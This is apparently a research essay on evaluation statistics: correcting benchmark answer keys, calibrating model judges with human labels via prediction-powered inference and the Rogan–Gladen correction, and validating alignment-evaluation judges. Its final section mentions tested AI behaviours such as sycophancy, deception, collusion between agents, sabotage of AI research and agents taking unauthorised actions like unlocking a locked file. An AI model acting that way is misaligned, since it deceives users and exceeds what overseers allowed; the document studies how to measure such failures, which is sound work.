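Researchers who evaluate medical tests have known about this problem for decades. In what they call discrepancy analysis, or discrepant resolution, someone compares a new test with an imperfect older one and investigates only the patients on whom the two disagree. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, reports that experts typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) describes a remedy in which evaluators apply the best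 available method to every disagreement and to a random sample of the agreements, then adjust the estimates for how the patients were chosen. The same design works for correcting a dataset's answer key.

### A correction procedure

1. **Freeze the old version.** Archive the files under their own version number, along with any individual votes and published scores. Record each change in a provenance record instead of overwriting the label.

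2. **Flag with several model families.** Have each model label the items without seeing the old key, and flag an item if any of them confidently contradicts it. In the example, a second model with the same accuracy and independent errors would flag about 90 more items, including 7 of the 8 hidden errors. Real models' errors overlap, so it would probably catch fewer. Where possible, use models unrelated to the leading tested systems.

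Reviewers can use agreement among models to decide which labels to check first, but not to decide which labels are correct. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both contradicted the answer key on a set of picture questions, they chose the same option 64–74% of the time, compared with 26–27% by chance. In some of those cases the models will be right and the key wrong, but in others both models will have made the same mistake.

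3. **Adjudicate blind.** Give experts the item and the guidelines, but neither the old label nor any model's answer, to avoid anchoring. Let them answer that the item has no single correct label or can't be answered. If the experts in the example saw the model's answers and accepted a quarter of its 92 wrong ones, its score would rise from 90.8% to 93.1%.

At least two experts should review each item if the budget allows. The two experts in Nahum and colleagues' study agreed on 75.7% of items at first and on 93.2% after discussion. Discussion often resolved a disagreement because one expert had spotted an inconsistency that the other missed. When an error comes from a faulty rule or script, reviewers should look for other items with the same fault, as Ye and colleagues did.

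4. **Sample the undisputed items.** Choose them at random and mix them with the disputed ones, so that the experts can't tell which are which. In the example, a sample of 200 would contain about two of the 8 hidden errors. Finding two suggests that the 836 undisputed labels contain about 8 errors in all, though the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 27. That is imprecise, but it does put a limit on how far shared errors could be inflating the model's score. The experts would label 364 items instead of 1,000.

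5. **Publish both keys.** Release the old and new labels side by side, with the reason for each change and a list of the undisputed items that the experts checked. Include the separate answers too. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* kept one corrected label per item for scoring but released every reviewer's choice and reasoning, so other researchers can still study the disagreements.

6. **Rescore all systems on both keys.** Use the same stored outputs each time, so that only the labels differ. If the systems that did the flagging gain more than the others, have experts check more of the undisputed items before announcing a new ranking. State the version beside every score. Ye and colleagues worked on the first version of MedCalc-Bench because most published results used it, even though its creators had begun to release corrected ones.

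Settling the disputes is not enough if the sample of undisputed items contains many errors. TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities named in text, was corrected in two stages. In 2020, researchers used disagreement among models to choose difficult examples for trained annotators to review, and added a control sample. A year later, another team relabelled the whole dataset.

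## Estimating a score from few human labels and many model labels

To estimate a system's overall score, a maintainer only needs to know how far the model's labels are off on average. People can measure this by labeling a small random sample, and the maintainer can then adjust the score for the whole set. Correcting an answer key takes more work, because experts have to settle every disputed label.

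Suppose a model judge reads 10,000 chatbot answers and passes 80% of them. The standard error, the typical error from sampling answers at random, is only 0.4 percentage points. But it doesn't include the error caused by the judge's mistakes, which judging another million answers wouldn't reduce. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) calculated 95% confidence intervals from raw judge scores. Such intervals should contain the true value about 95% of the time, but none did in 50 repetitions.

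A model judge's scores can need correction even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated comparisons in which there was no real difference. In one case the judge had a kappa of 0.81 with people, yet tests on its raw scores gave a significant result about 37% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

To correct the 80%, people label 400 further answers, drawn at random from the same source, and the judge grades those as well.

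| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: pass | 280 | 16 | 296 |
| People: fail | 40 | 64 | 104 |
| Total | 320 | 80 | 400 |

Of the 400 answers with human labels, people pass 296, or 74%. The judge passes 40 answers (10%) that people fail, and fails 16 (4%) that people pass. The standard error of the 74% figure is √(0.74 × 0.26 / 400), or 2.2 points, and the methods below are meant to reduce it by using the 10,000 judged answers. These methods also work when a model wrote the reference labels, in which case a "pass" means that the system's answer matches the label.

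### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, subtracts the judge's average error from its score on the large set:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the large set − (judge's pass rate in the sample − people's pass rate in the sample)

In the example, the judge is too generous by 10 − 4 = 6 points, so the estimate is 80 − 6 = 74%.

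The estimate is right on average no matter how bad the judge is, because the sample measures the judge's error directly. The sample must be random and come from the same source as the large set. Most versions of PPI also assume that earlier results didn't affect which items were chosen for labeling, although *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer versions that drop this assumption.

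A bad judge makes the estimate less precise. The judge's error is +1 on 10% of the answers, −1 on 4% and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.06² = 0.136. With 10,000 judged answers and 400 human labels, the standard error is √(0.16 / 10,000 + 0.136 / 400), or 1.9 points. Almost all of that comes from estimating the judge's error with only 400 human labels, so more judged answers would hardly help.

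#### The tuned version

Plain PPI can be less precise than the human labels alone if the judge's verdicts have little to do with people's. The tuned version, known as PPI++, avoids this by giving the judge a weight, λ:

estimate = people's pass rate in the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. For *n* human labels and *N* judged answers, the most precise choice is

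λ = covariance of the two verdicts / ((1 + *n*/*N*) × variance of the judge's verdicts)

The covariance is the share of answers that both the human and the model pass minus the share expected by chance, or 0.70 − 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.108. The variance is 0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16, so λ is 0.65. The estimate is again 74%, and the standard error falls to 1.7 points.

Matching this precision with human labels alone would take *n* / (1 − ρ² / (1 + *n*/*N*)) labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. Here ρ² is 0.38, so it would take about 630. Using the judge therefore saved the maintainer about 230 human labels.

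### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The other main method comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen used it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It uses the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of good answers that it passes (here 280 / 296 = 94.6%), and its specificity, which is the share of bad answers that it fails (here 64 / 104 = 61.5%).

If people would pass a share θ of the answers, the judge passes

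sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is (0.80 + 0.615 − 1) / (0.946 + 0.615 − 1), which is also 74%. The denominator, 0.56, is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to people's. Dividing by a small J magnifies sampling errors. The standard error here is about 2.9 points, which is larger than the standard error from using the 400 human labels alone.

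All the methods agree in this example because the judge happens to pass 80% of both sets. If it had passed 78% of the large set instead, PPI would give 72%, tuned PPI 72.7% and Rogan–Gladen 70.4%. The tuned PPI formula produces all three estimates, with a weight of 1 for PPI, 0.65 for tuned PPI and 1/J (1.78) for Rogan–Gladen.

The weights differ because the methods assume different causes for the 2-point gap. Tuned PPI assumes that the sample contained, by chance, slightly too many answers that the judge marks as good, and so probably slightly too many good ones. Rogan–Gladen treats the gap as a real difference in quality between the two sets, which the judge's mistakes make look smaller than it is.

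### How many human labels a judge can save

In the worked example, adding judge labels made the estimate from 400 human labels as precise as one from 630 human labels alone, a factor of 1.6. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that for yes-or-no scores from a random sample, no unbiased method can beat tuned PPI, and the factor cannot exceed 1 / (1 − ρ²) even with unlimited judge labels.

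They then proved that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with people no more often than the tested system succeeds. The factor is then at most 2, so using the judge reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose 100 of a system's 1,000 answers are bad, and the judge mislabels 100 of the 1,000. At best, the judge catches all 100 bad answers, and its 100 mistakes are all good answers that it marks as bad. Every answer it passes is then good, but only half of the 200 it marks as bad really are.

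Those coin flips limit how much the judge can help. Without the judge, the variance per answer is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. With it, a fifth of the answers have a variance of 0.25 and the rest have none, so the average is 0.05. That is 56% of the original variance, which makes the factor 1 / 0.56 = 1.8. For a system that fails on a share *f* of its answers, the fraction of the variance that remains is 1 / (2(1 − *f*)), which is always more than half. A judge that makes more mistakes, or misses some of the failures, reduces the variance less.

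The worked example does not meet this condition, because the judge agrees with people on 86% of the answers and the system succeeds on 74%. Dorner and colleagues give a looser limit for such cases. If the judge makes ε times as many mistakes as the system (ε ≤ 1), the factor is at most 2/ε. In the example, this limit is 3.7, well above the actual factor of 1.6.

Evaluations of frontier systems often meet the condition, because a newly released model may well be better at the task than any model available to judge it. On a test with two possible answers, the judge's agreement is its own accuracy, so the limit applies whenever the tested system is at least as accurate as the judge. The limit also applies to many safety tests. If people consider 99% of a chatbot's answers safe, the limit applies unless the judge agrees with them on more than 99% of the answers.

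A judge can do better when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or when there is enough data to train a specialised judge. Evaluators still need to test small, cheap models, and it is easy to find a stronger judge for these.

A judge that often agrees with people doesn't necessarily reduce the number of human labels needed. Suppose people pass 95% of a system's answers, and a judge fails a random 5% without reading any. The judge agrees with people 90.5% of the time and its average error is zero, but its verdicts are uncorrelated with theirs (ρ = 0), so they save no human labels.

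#### Savings in practice

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for several judges on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It stayed below 2, often well below, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, the factor with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some systems but never reached it. Letting a judge give probabilities instead of plain verdicts raised the factor somewhat, and it slightly exceeded 2 when Llama 3.1 405B judged Llama 3 70B, which was 5% less accurate. These models are old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are used.

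Model labels can still be useful when they reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of less than 2. In *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, Divekar (2026) estimated the share of a search system's top four results that were relevant. With human labels for 30 queries, the standard error was 4.45. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's labels for 60,000 queries reduced it to 3.50, the same as would be expected from human labels alone for about 48 queries.

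Judging those 60,000 queries cost $946, a lot for the equivalent of 18 more labelled queries. But Divekar found that 3,000 queries worked almost as well, and at the same price per query they would cost about $47. Gains levelled off once there were about 100 model labels per human label. In a second test, the model's labels alone were not enough to distinguish three versions of a commercial search system. Combining 8,400 model judgements with 100 human labels identified the best version, which a live trial with customers later confirmed.

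Arawjo suggests using a judge only if ρ² is at least 0.4 and discarding it if ρ² is below 0.2. In simulations, adding the labels of a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels. The judge in the worked example has a ρ² just below 0.4.

### Which method gives the narrowest interval

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that tuned PPI is the most precise of the three methods in large samples, followed by plain PPI and then Rogan–Gladen. The proof covers yes-or-no labels when the items labeled by humans are chosen at random. In simulations with 2,000 items, the intervals from tuned PPI were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both good and bad answers, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as tuned PPI's.

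They also tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The task was to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals, using a tenth of the votes as human labels and GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. The 90% intervals had these average widths, on a scale where 1 covers every possible win rate:

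| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| Tuned PPI | 0.27–0.30 |
| Plain PPI | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The order matches the theory, but the judges don't seem to have helped much. A tenth of the votes was only 41–49 per pair of models, and a standard interval from that many human labels alone would be about 0.25 wide. The judges agreed with people too weakly to add much, with J at 0.31 or less for four of the six combinations of judge and rival.

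Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan–Gladen, but they reached a similar conclusion about older Chatbot Arena data. It was not more precise than human labels alone with any of the seven judges they tested, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. By their formula, if a judge is equally accurate on good and bad answers, Rogan–Gladen can beat human labels alone only when that accuracy is above about 85%, and the judge must be more accurate still when the pass rate is far from 50%. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough for Rogan–Gladen to beat human labels alone.

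Some newer methods accept a small bias in return for more precision. The limit set by Dorner and colleagues doesn't apply to them, because it covers only unbiased methods. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the system's failure rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and making separate estimates for each group reduced it by up to about 30%. The gains were largest when there were few human labels.

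### When the human sample doesn't match the test data

Rogan–Gladen's advantage is that the human sample can have a different pass rate from the test data. Suppose the 400 human labels came from an older set of answers, of which people passed only 50%, and the judge had the same sensitivity and specificity. The judge would have passed 66.5% of that set, so its average error there would be 16.5 points instead of 6. The true pass rate on the new data would still be 74%.

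| Method | Standard error with a matching sample | Estimate from the older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.2 points | 50% |
| Tuned PPI | 1.7 points | 58% |
| Plain PPI | 1.9 points | 63% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.9 points | 74% |

Tuned PPI is the most precise method when the samples match, but here it is further off than plain PPI because it relies more on the old human labels. Lee and colleagues also found that PPI became biased, while Rogan–Gladen did not, in a simulation where they kept the test data's pass rate at 50% and varied the human sample's pass rate from 25% to 75%.

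The simulation kept the judge's sensitivity and specificity constant, so it doesn't test whether they stay constant in practice. A set of answers with a lower pass rate often contains harder questions or subtler mistakes, and a judge may miss more of those.

Published studies sometimes rely on the assumption without being able to check it. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used Rogan–Gladen to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. None of the labelled pairs used to measure the judge's errors came from two human reviewers, but the study applied the correction to such pairs too. It calls this "a plausible but untested assumption".

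The safest design is to have humans label a fresh random sample of the data being scored, then estimate the score with tuned PPI. Rogan–Gladen makes sense when only older human labels are available and there is good reason to think the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on the new data.

### What goes wrong with very small samples

An unbiased method still gives an imprecise estimate when there are very few human labels. With 30 human labels instead of 400, the standard error in the worked example would be about 6.3 points even with tuned PPI, and the 95% interval would run from roughly 62% to 86%. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each system or condition, and his software doesn't report corrected results for fewer than 15.

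Small samples can also make a judge look perfect. If the judge agrees with people on all 30 labels, PPI estimates its average error as zero and assigns no uncertainty to the correction. But a judge that is wrong on 10% of answers would still agree with people on all 30 about 4% of the time. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up items to the labelled sample, one that the judge wrongly passes and one that it wrongly fails. This keeps the estimated bias at zero but widens the interval.

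Another mistake is to use the same human labels to improve the judge and later to measure its errors. Even changing the prompt after looking at a few disagreements makes the judge seem more accurate than it is. *Statistical Optimality of Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) simulated a stronger version of this problem, fitting a prediction model to the labelled items and then reusing them for the correction. With a tenth of the items labelled, the intervals contained the true value only about 79% of the time. Splitting the labels, so that no item was used for both fitting and correction, largely solved the problem.

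Rogan–Gladen is especially fragile because it estimates sensitivity and specificity from separate parts of the sample. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct estimates of how often models recommended products that weren't in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity estimate came from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of customer transactions handled by AI agents, although people confirmed 23. Rogan–Gladen can't correct for these missed defects, because when the judge's rate is zero, the corrected rate is always zero or less.

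Rare outcomes are difficult for PPI too. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which uses a model's predictions to choose the items people label, reports that its intervals missed the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. Evaluations of rare harms therefore need a different way to choose which items people label.

### Why each tested system needs its own correction

A maintainer who has paid for 400 human labels on one system may be tempted to reuse the resulting correction for the next. If the judge also passes 80% of the second system's answers, both PPI and Rogan–Gladen would then give it 74%, the same score as the first.

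But suppose the second system's mistakes are harder for the judge to spot. Of its answers, 15% pass only with the judge and 3% pass only with people, so people pass 68% in total. Reusing the first system's correction gives a score 6 points too high and hides a clear difference between the systems. The judge's sensitivity hardly changed, from 94.6% to 95.6%, but its specificity fell from 61.5% to 53.1%. Systems often differ in this way because a judge misses more of the errors that it shares with the tested system.

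Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derived the size of the error when Rogan–Gladen reuses another system's labels:

bias = (θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity) / J

θ is the new system's true pass rate, the changes are from the old system to the new one, and J comes from the old system. In the example, this is (0.68 × 0.010 + 0.32 × 0.084) / 0.56, or 6 points. With a J of 0.2 instead, the same changes would cause an error of about 17 points.

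Changing the estimation method doesn't avoid the problem. Fiedler proved that when the human labels are for another system's outputs, prediction-powered inference (PPI) is unbiased only if its weight is 1/J, where J is the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus one. With that weight, PPI becomes the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which requires the judge to have the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems.

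Fiedler also tested this on real answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges read a model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. Gemma 3 12B's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. The results below are for Mistral Large as the judge.

| Method | Source of the correction | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
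|---|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | none | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | Qwen's answers only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Tuned PPI | each model's own answers | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 75% of Gemma's. Reusing Qwen's correction for Gemma made the comparison much worse than making no correction, and the resulting interval put the wrong model ahead. Tuned PPI put the right model ahead but overestimated the lead, and its interval just missed the true value. That may be bad luck with one random sample, because PPI is unbiased over repeated samples.

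Tuned PPI did this with the same total number of labels, half for each model, so dividing the labels between the systems worked better than using them all on one. The same was true for mathematics, where the models were almost equally accurate. Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, while tuned PPI put it 0.9 points behind. The estimated difference in J between the two models in mathematics was small enough to be chance, so finding no clear difference in J is not enough to justify sharing a correction.

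A maintainer can check whether an old correction still works for a new system by having people label a few of the new system's answers. Landesberg and Narayan ran this check on five versions of a chatbot, though with GPT-5 in place of people. A correction fitted on the basic version worked for a copy of it, a more expensive model and a version with a different prompt. For a deliberately unhelpful version, it overestimated the score by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

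Such a test catches large errors but easily misses small ones. With 100 human labels on the second system in the example above, the judge's measured average error would have a margin of about ±8 points, which is too wide to detect the 6-point mistake reliably. Detecting it would take about as much labelling as fitting a new correction, which would also improve the estimate.

Correcting each system's score separately still leaves some uncertainty in the comparison. If two systems each have a standard error of 1.7 points and the samples are independent, a lead must be nearly 5 points to be statistically significant. Having people label both systems' answers to the same questions usually reduces the lead needed, because a hard question tends to lower both scores. Fiedler advises publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each system alongside the corrected scores, with intervals,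 and stating which systems' answers people labelled.

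## Which human labels an alignment evaluation should keep

Alignment evaluations test whether an AI system behaves as its developers and users intend. Their labels record whether an answer is harmful, whether the system refused a request, was honest, or flattered the user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy), or whether an agent took an unauthorised action in a long transcript. Developers now leave most of this grading to models because serious failures are rare, transcripts are slow to read, and every new model needs testing.

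OpenAI uses a model it calls an autograder to check whether answers to disallowed requests violate its policies. Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, automates the whole test. An auditor model plays the user and makes up any tool results, the tested system responds, and a judge model scores the transcript for traits such as deception and sycophancy. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute uses it to test whether models would sabotage AI research.

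The judges produce far more labels than people could. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of Anthropic's main alignment test, describes 2,300 sessions per model, each scored on about 30 traits, or roughly 69,000 scores per model. Anthropic relied on this audit when it called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used three judges to score 362 transcripts from each tested model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of the judges, and GPT-5.2 is closely related to another judge, GPT-5.1. The results may be accurate, but errors that the two models share with the judges could also have improved them. The announcement doesn't compare the judges' scores with human labels.

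### How people have checked the judges

Bloom, another Anthropic tool, creates many scenarios around one behaviour and measures how often it occurs. To check its judge model, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (*Bloom*, 2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 models. Claude Opus 4.1 came closest, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 0.75. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model and the people ranked the transcripts identically. Opus agreed with people most at very low and very high scores, which is useful because Bloom counts a behaviour as present when it scores at least 7 out of 10.

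The correlation of 0.86 is probably slightly too high. Gupta and colleagues had refined the judge's instructions using mistakes made by these same two models, and they chose the best of 11 judges using the same 40 transcripts. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.74 to 0.93. There were also only about three transcripts for each of the 12 behaviours, too few to tell which behaviours the judge misreads.

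*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) tested whether coding agents do more than the user asked. To make the tests more realistic, an auditor model took over real coding sessions partway through. One person, who hadn't seen the judge models' verdicts, labelled 30 of the 900 transcripts, including some the judges had marked positive, negative and borderline. Including all three kinds was a good way to choose transcripts, but the sample was tiny. One judge matched the person on 7 of 10 transcripts, which is compatible with a true agreement rate anywhere from 40% to 90%. Lim and Neo acknowledge that they had too few labels to put a limit on the judges' error rates.

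Four other evaluations from 2026 used several raters. *Pressure Reveals Character* tests how models behave in difficult scenarios, *EUDAIMONIA* checks chatbots' answers for undesirable patterns, *Colosseum* tests for collusion between AI agents, and *The Granularity Gap* measures sycophancy in Google's Gemini models.

| Evaluation | Who labelled | What they labelled | Blind | Agreement among people | Agreement with the judge |
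|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | the developers | 40 transcripts | unknown | unknown | Spearman 0.86 |
| Lim and Neo | one person | 30 transcripts | yes | none (one rater) | 7 of 10, for one judge |
| *Pressure Reveals Character* | 50 people recruited online | scenarios | unknown | alpha 0.73 | Spearman 0.75 |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | six people | 90 answers, two raters each | unknown | kappa 0.76 | kappa 0.71 |
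| *Colosseum* | three people | 36 transcripts, under three rubrics | transcripts blinded | unknown | tau 0.67, 0.37 and 0.42 |
| *The Granularity Gap* | five people with ties to the author | 73 answers, 236 labels | unknown | kappa 0.58 in pairs, 0.31 across all five | kappa 0.78 |

*EUDAIMONIA* has the most convincing result because it compares the judge with individual people and those people with each other. The judge agreed with them almost as well as another person would have. *The Granularity Gap* instead compares its judge with the raters' consensus, which makes the judge's agreement look better relative to agreement between pairs of individuals. It also withdraws a kappa of 0.71 that an earlier version reported for three of its raters.

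A judge model can agree closely with people on overall scores and still disagree with them about which failures occurred. In *Pressure Reveals Character*, the judge's scores tracked people's closely. Raters and the judge also marked which good and bad behaviours they had seen in each scenario, and the judge's F1 score against the human majority was 0.69 for the good behaviours and only 0.11 for the bad ones. F1 can be unstable when there are few failures to find, but a developer who wanted to know what had gone wrong would still get quite different answers from the judge and from people.

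### The argument over human labels

Human labels have serious faults too. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students choose the better of two answers. Different students saw each pair in opposite orders, and their choices conflicted on 14.5% of easy pairs and 33.2% of hard ones. The most consistent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, contradicted itself on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones.

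Feng and colleagues conclude that human labels may not be a reliable gold standard. But their comparison favours the models, because it measures one model's agreement with itself against agreement between different people. A judge can also be consistent without being accurate, for example by always choosing the longer answer. In their tests, the less consistent models tended to make more errors on benchmarks with answer keys, so low consistency is a useful warning sign, but high consistency can't show what people would have preferred.

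Chehbouni and colleagues argue that agreement with people means little if the human labels don't measure the right thing. Their example is SummEval, a set of machine-written summaries that researchers often use to validate model judges. Its annotators compared five summaries at a time and rated their fluency from 1 to 5. Later studies gave their judges other definitions and scales, and one confused poor fluency with "disfluency", a term for interrupted speech. Correlating the judges' scores with the annotators' scores then compares answers to different questions.

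Some labels don't require human opinions. Evaluators can run a program's tests or put a proof through a proof checker, and a strong model may well be more accurate than a tired annotator on facts that are harder to check. Evaluators can also set the right answer in advance by making a model behave in a known way. Gupta and colleagues used hidden instructions to give models ten odd behaviors, and Bloom distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine of them. The exception was self-promotion, and when the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one.

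Many alignment labels combine a fact with a judgement about what people would accept. In one of Lim and Neo's tests, an agent has to edit a file that turns out to be locked. The log records whether the agent unlocked the file, but whether it should have depends on what the user would have allowed.

| Label | What a log, test or source can settle | What needs human judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer | whether the information is correct | whether the risk outweighs the legitimate uses |
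| Refusal | whether the system provided what the user asked for | whether it should have |
| Dishonesty | whether a statement matches the facts or the log | whether a true but partial answer misleads people |
| Sycophancy | whether the system dropped a correct answer when the user objected | whether praise or sympathy is excessive |
| Misaligned conduct | which files, accounts or tools the agent used | whether the user would have agreed to it |

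An alignment evaluation should keep human labels for the questions in the last column, because a model can only predict those labels. Developers can settle some of these questions in advance with a written policy, but people still have to decide whether the judge applies the policy as the developers meant it.

The noise in human labels is a reason to collect them more carefully. Some of it comes from vague questions, and people can agree closely when the question is specific. For *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026), three people independently labelled 2,264 individual actions by computer-using agents as aligned or as one of three kinds of misaligned action, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.84). Adding raters can correct the scattered mistakes that remain.

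People who read transcripts also notice problems that nobody thought to score. After Anthropic made Petri's scenarios more realistic, several models became less likely to take drastic action without being asked. Staff who read the transcripts found that some models had overlooked the opportunity, which was now harder to spot, so the change did not necessarily mean better behaviour.

### Estimating how many failures a judge misses

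Suppose a judge reads 10,000 transcripts and flags 200 as harmful. People check all 200 and confirm 150, so the judge's precision (the share of its flags that are right) is 75%. To estimate how many harmful transcripts it missed, people also label 500 drawn at random from the 9,800 it didn't flag, and find that 5 are harmful.

| Judge's verdict | Transcripts | Labelled by people | Harmful in the sample | Estimated harmful in total |
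|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,800 | 500 | 5 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 700 | 155 | 248 |

Five in 500 is 1%, and 1% of 9,800 is 98. The judge therefore caught about 150 of 248 harmful transcripts, so its recall (the share of harmful transcripts it finds) is about 60%. This estimate is rough because it depends on only five findings. The 95% interval for the number missed runs from about 42 to 227, so recall could be anywhere from 40% to 78%.

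Checking only the flagged transcripts would have revealed none of this. Suppose the judge flags 200 of a second system's transcripts and people again confirm 150, but this time the judge misses 300 harmful ones. The second system fails 4.5% of the time and the first about 2.5%, yet the check gives the same result for both.

Many projects have people check only what the judge flags, because this is an efficient way to find bad behaviour. Petri's judges pass the most concerning transcripts to people, according to Anthropic. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 answers to harmful requests, all of which an automatic judge had flagged. The researchers reasoned that most of the other answers were obvious refusals, so labelling them would waste the budget. That is true if the aim is to study false alarms, but estimating misses requires labels for unflagged answers too. A few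 hundred chosen at random are enough for a rough figure.

Human mistakes matter more when harm is rare. If raters wrongly call 1% of harmless transcripts harmful, they will report about 5 misses in a sample of 500 even when the judge has missed nothing. Several people therefore need to read each transcript in the sample, and an expert should confirm the few apparent misses.

#### Sampling more where misses are likely

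A maintainer can get a more precise estimate from the same 500 labels by using the judge's scores to group the transcripts before sampling. Suppose 800 of the unflagged transcripts have middling scores and the other 9,000 have low ones, and people label 250 from each group. Each labelled transcript then represents 3.2 transcripts in the middling group (800 / 250) and 36 in the low group (9,000 / 250). Finding 25 harmful transcripts in the middling group would add 80 to the estimate, and finding one in the low group would add 36.

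If 10% of the middle-scoring transcripts and 0.2% of the low-scoring ones are harmful, the standard error of the estimated number of missed harmful transcripts is about 30, compared with 44 for a plain random sample. The gain depends on the judge's scores being informative. Leaving out the low-scoring group would be a mistake, because it contains the failures that the judge didn't suspect.

#### What zero misses can prove

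Another way to test a judge is to give it transcripts that people already know are harmful. By the rule of three, when an event doesn't occur in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the judge catches all of 300 harmful transcripts, the upper limit on its miss rate is therefore about 1%, because a judge with a 1% miss rate would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049).

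The limit applies only to harmful transcripts like those 300. If the 300 are blatant, a judge could catch them all and still miss 40% of the subtler failures in ordinary use. If people found them by checking the judge's own flags, the judge will catch them all again, so the test can't show what it misses.

Finding 300 cases by random reading is rarely practical, because at the rate in the example people would have to read about 12,000 transcripts. More realistic sources are past incidents, other models' failures and models that researchers have instructed to misbehave. These cases can show that a judge misses obvious harm, but they can't replace the random sample of unflagged transcripts.

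Even if people had found nothing harmful in the random sample of 500 unflagged transcripts, by the rule of three the rate of harmful transcripts could still be as high as 0.6%, or 59 of the 9,800.

### How judges age

A judge that passed a check last year may do worse on this year's systems. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*. They trained nine small judges to pick the right answer when shown a right and a wrong answer to the same question. The training answers came from older, weaker models, which solved 17–26% of a set of maths problems, and the test answers came from stronger models, which solved 42–50%.

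All nine judges were 0.9–6.2 percentage points less accurate on the stronger models' answers. When the judges were instead trained on those answers, their accuracy on them rose by 0.3–7.6 points. Eight of the nine retrained judges did better on the newer answers than on the old ones, so the newer answers weren't simply harder to judge.

In 17 of 18 comparisons, judges were also less accurate on questions that weren't in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. Testing such a judge on new answers to familiar questions would therefore overstate how well it handles new scenarios.

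Singh and colleagues tested small judges trained for one task, and every question had a definite answer. A frontier model working from a written prompt may lose accuracy more slowly, or in a different way. They didn't test judgements about harm or honesty, which have no answer key for detecting a judge's loss of accuracy.

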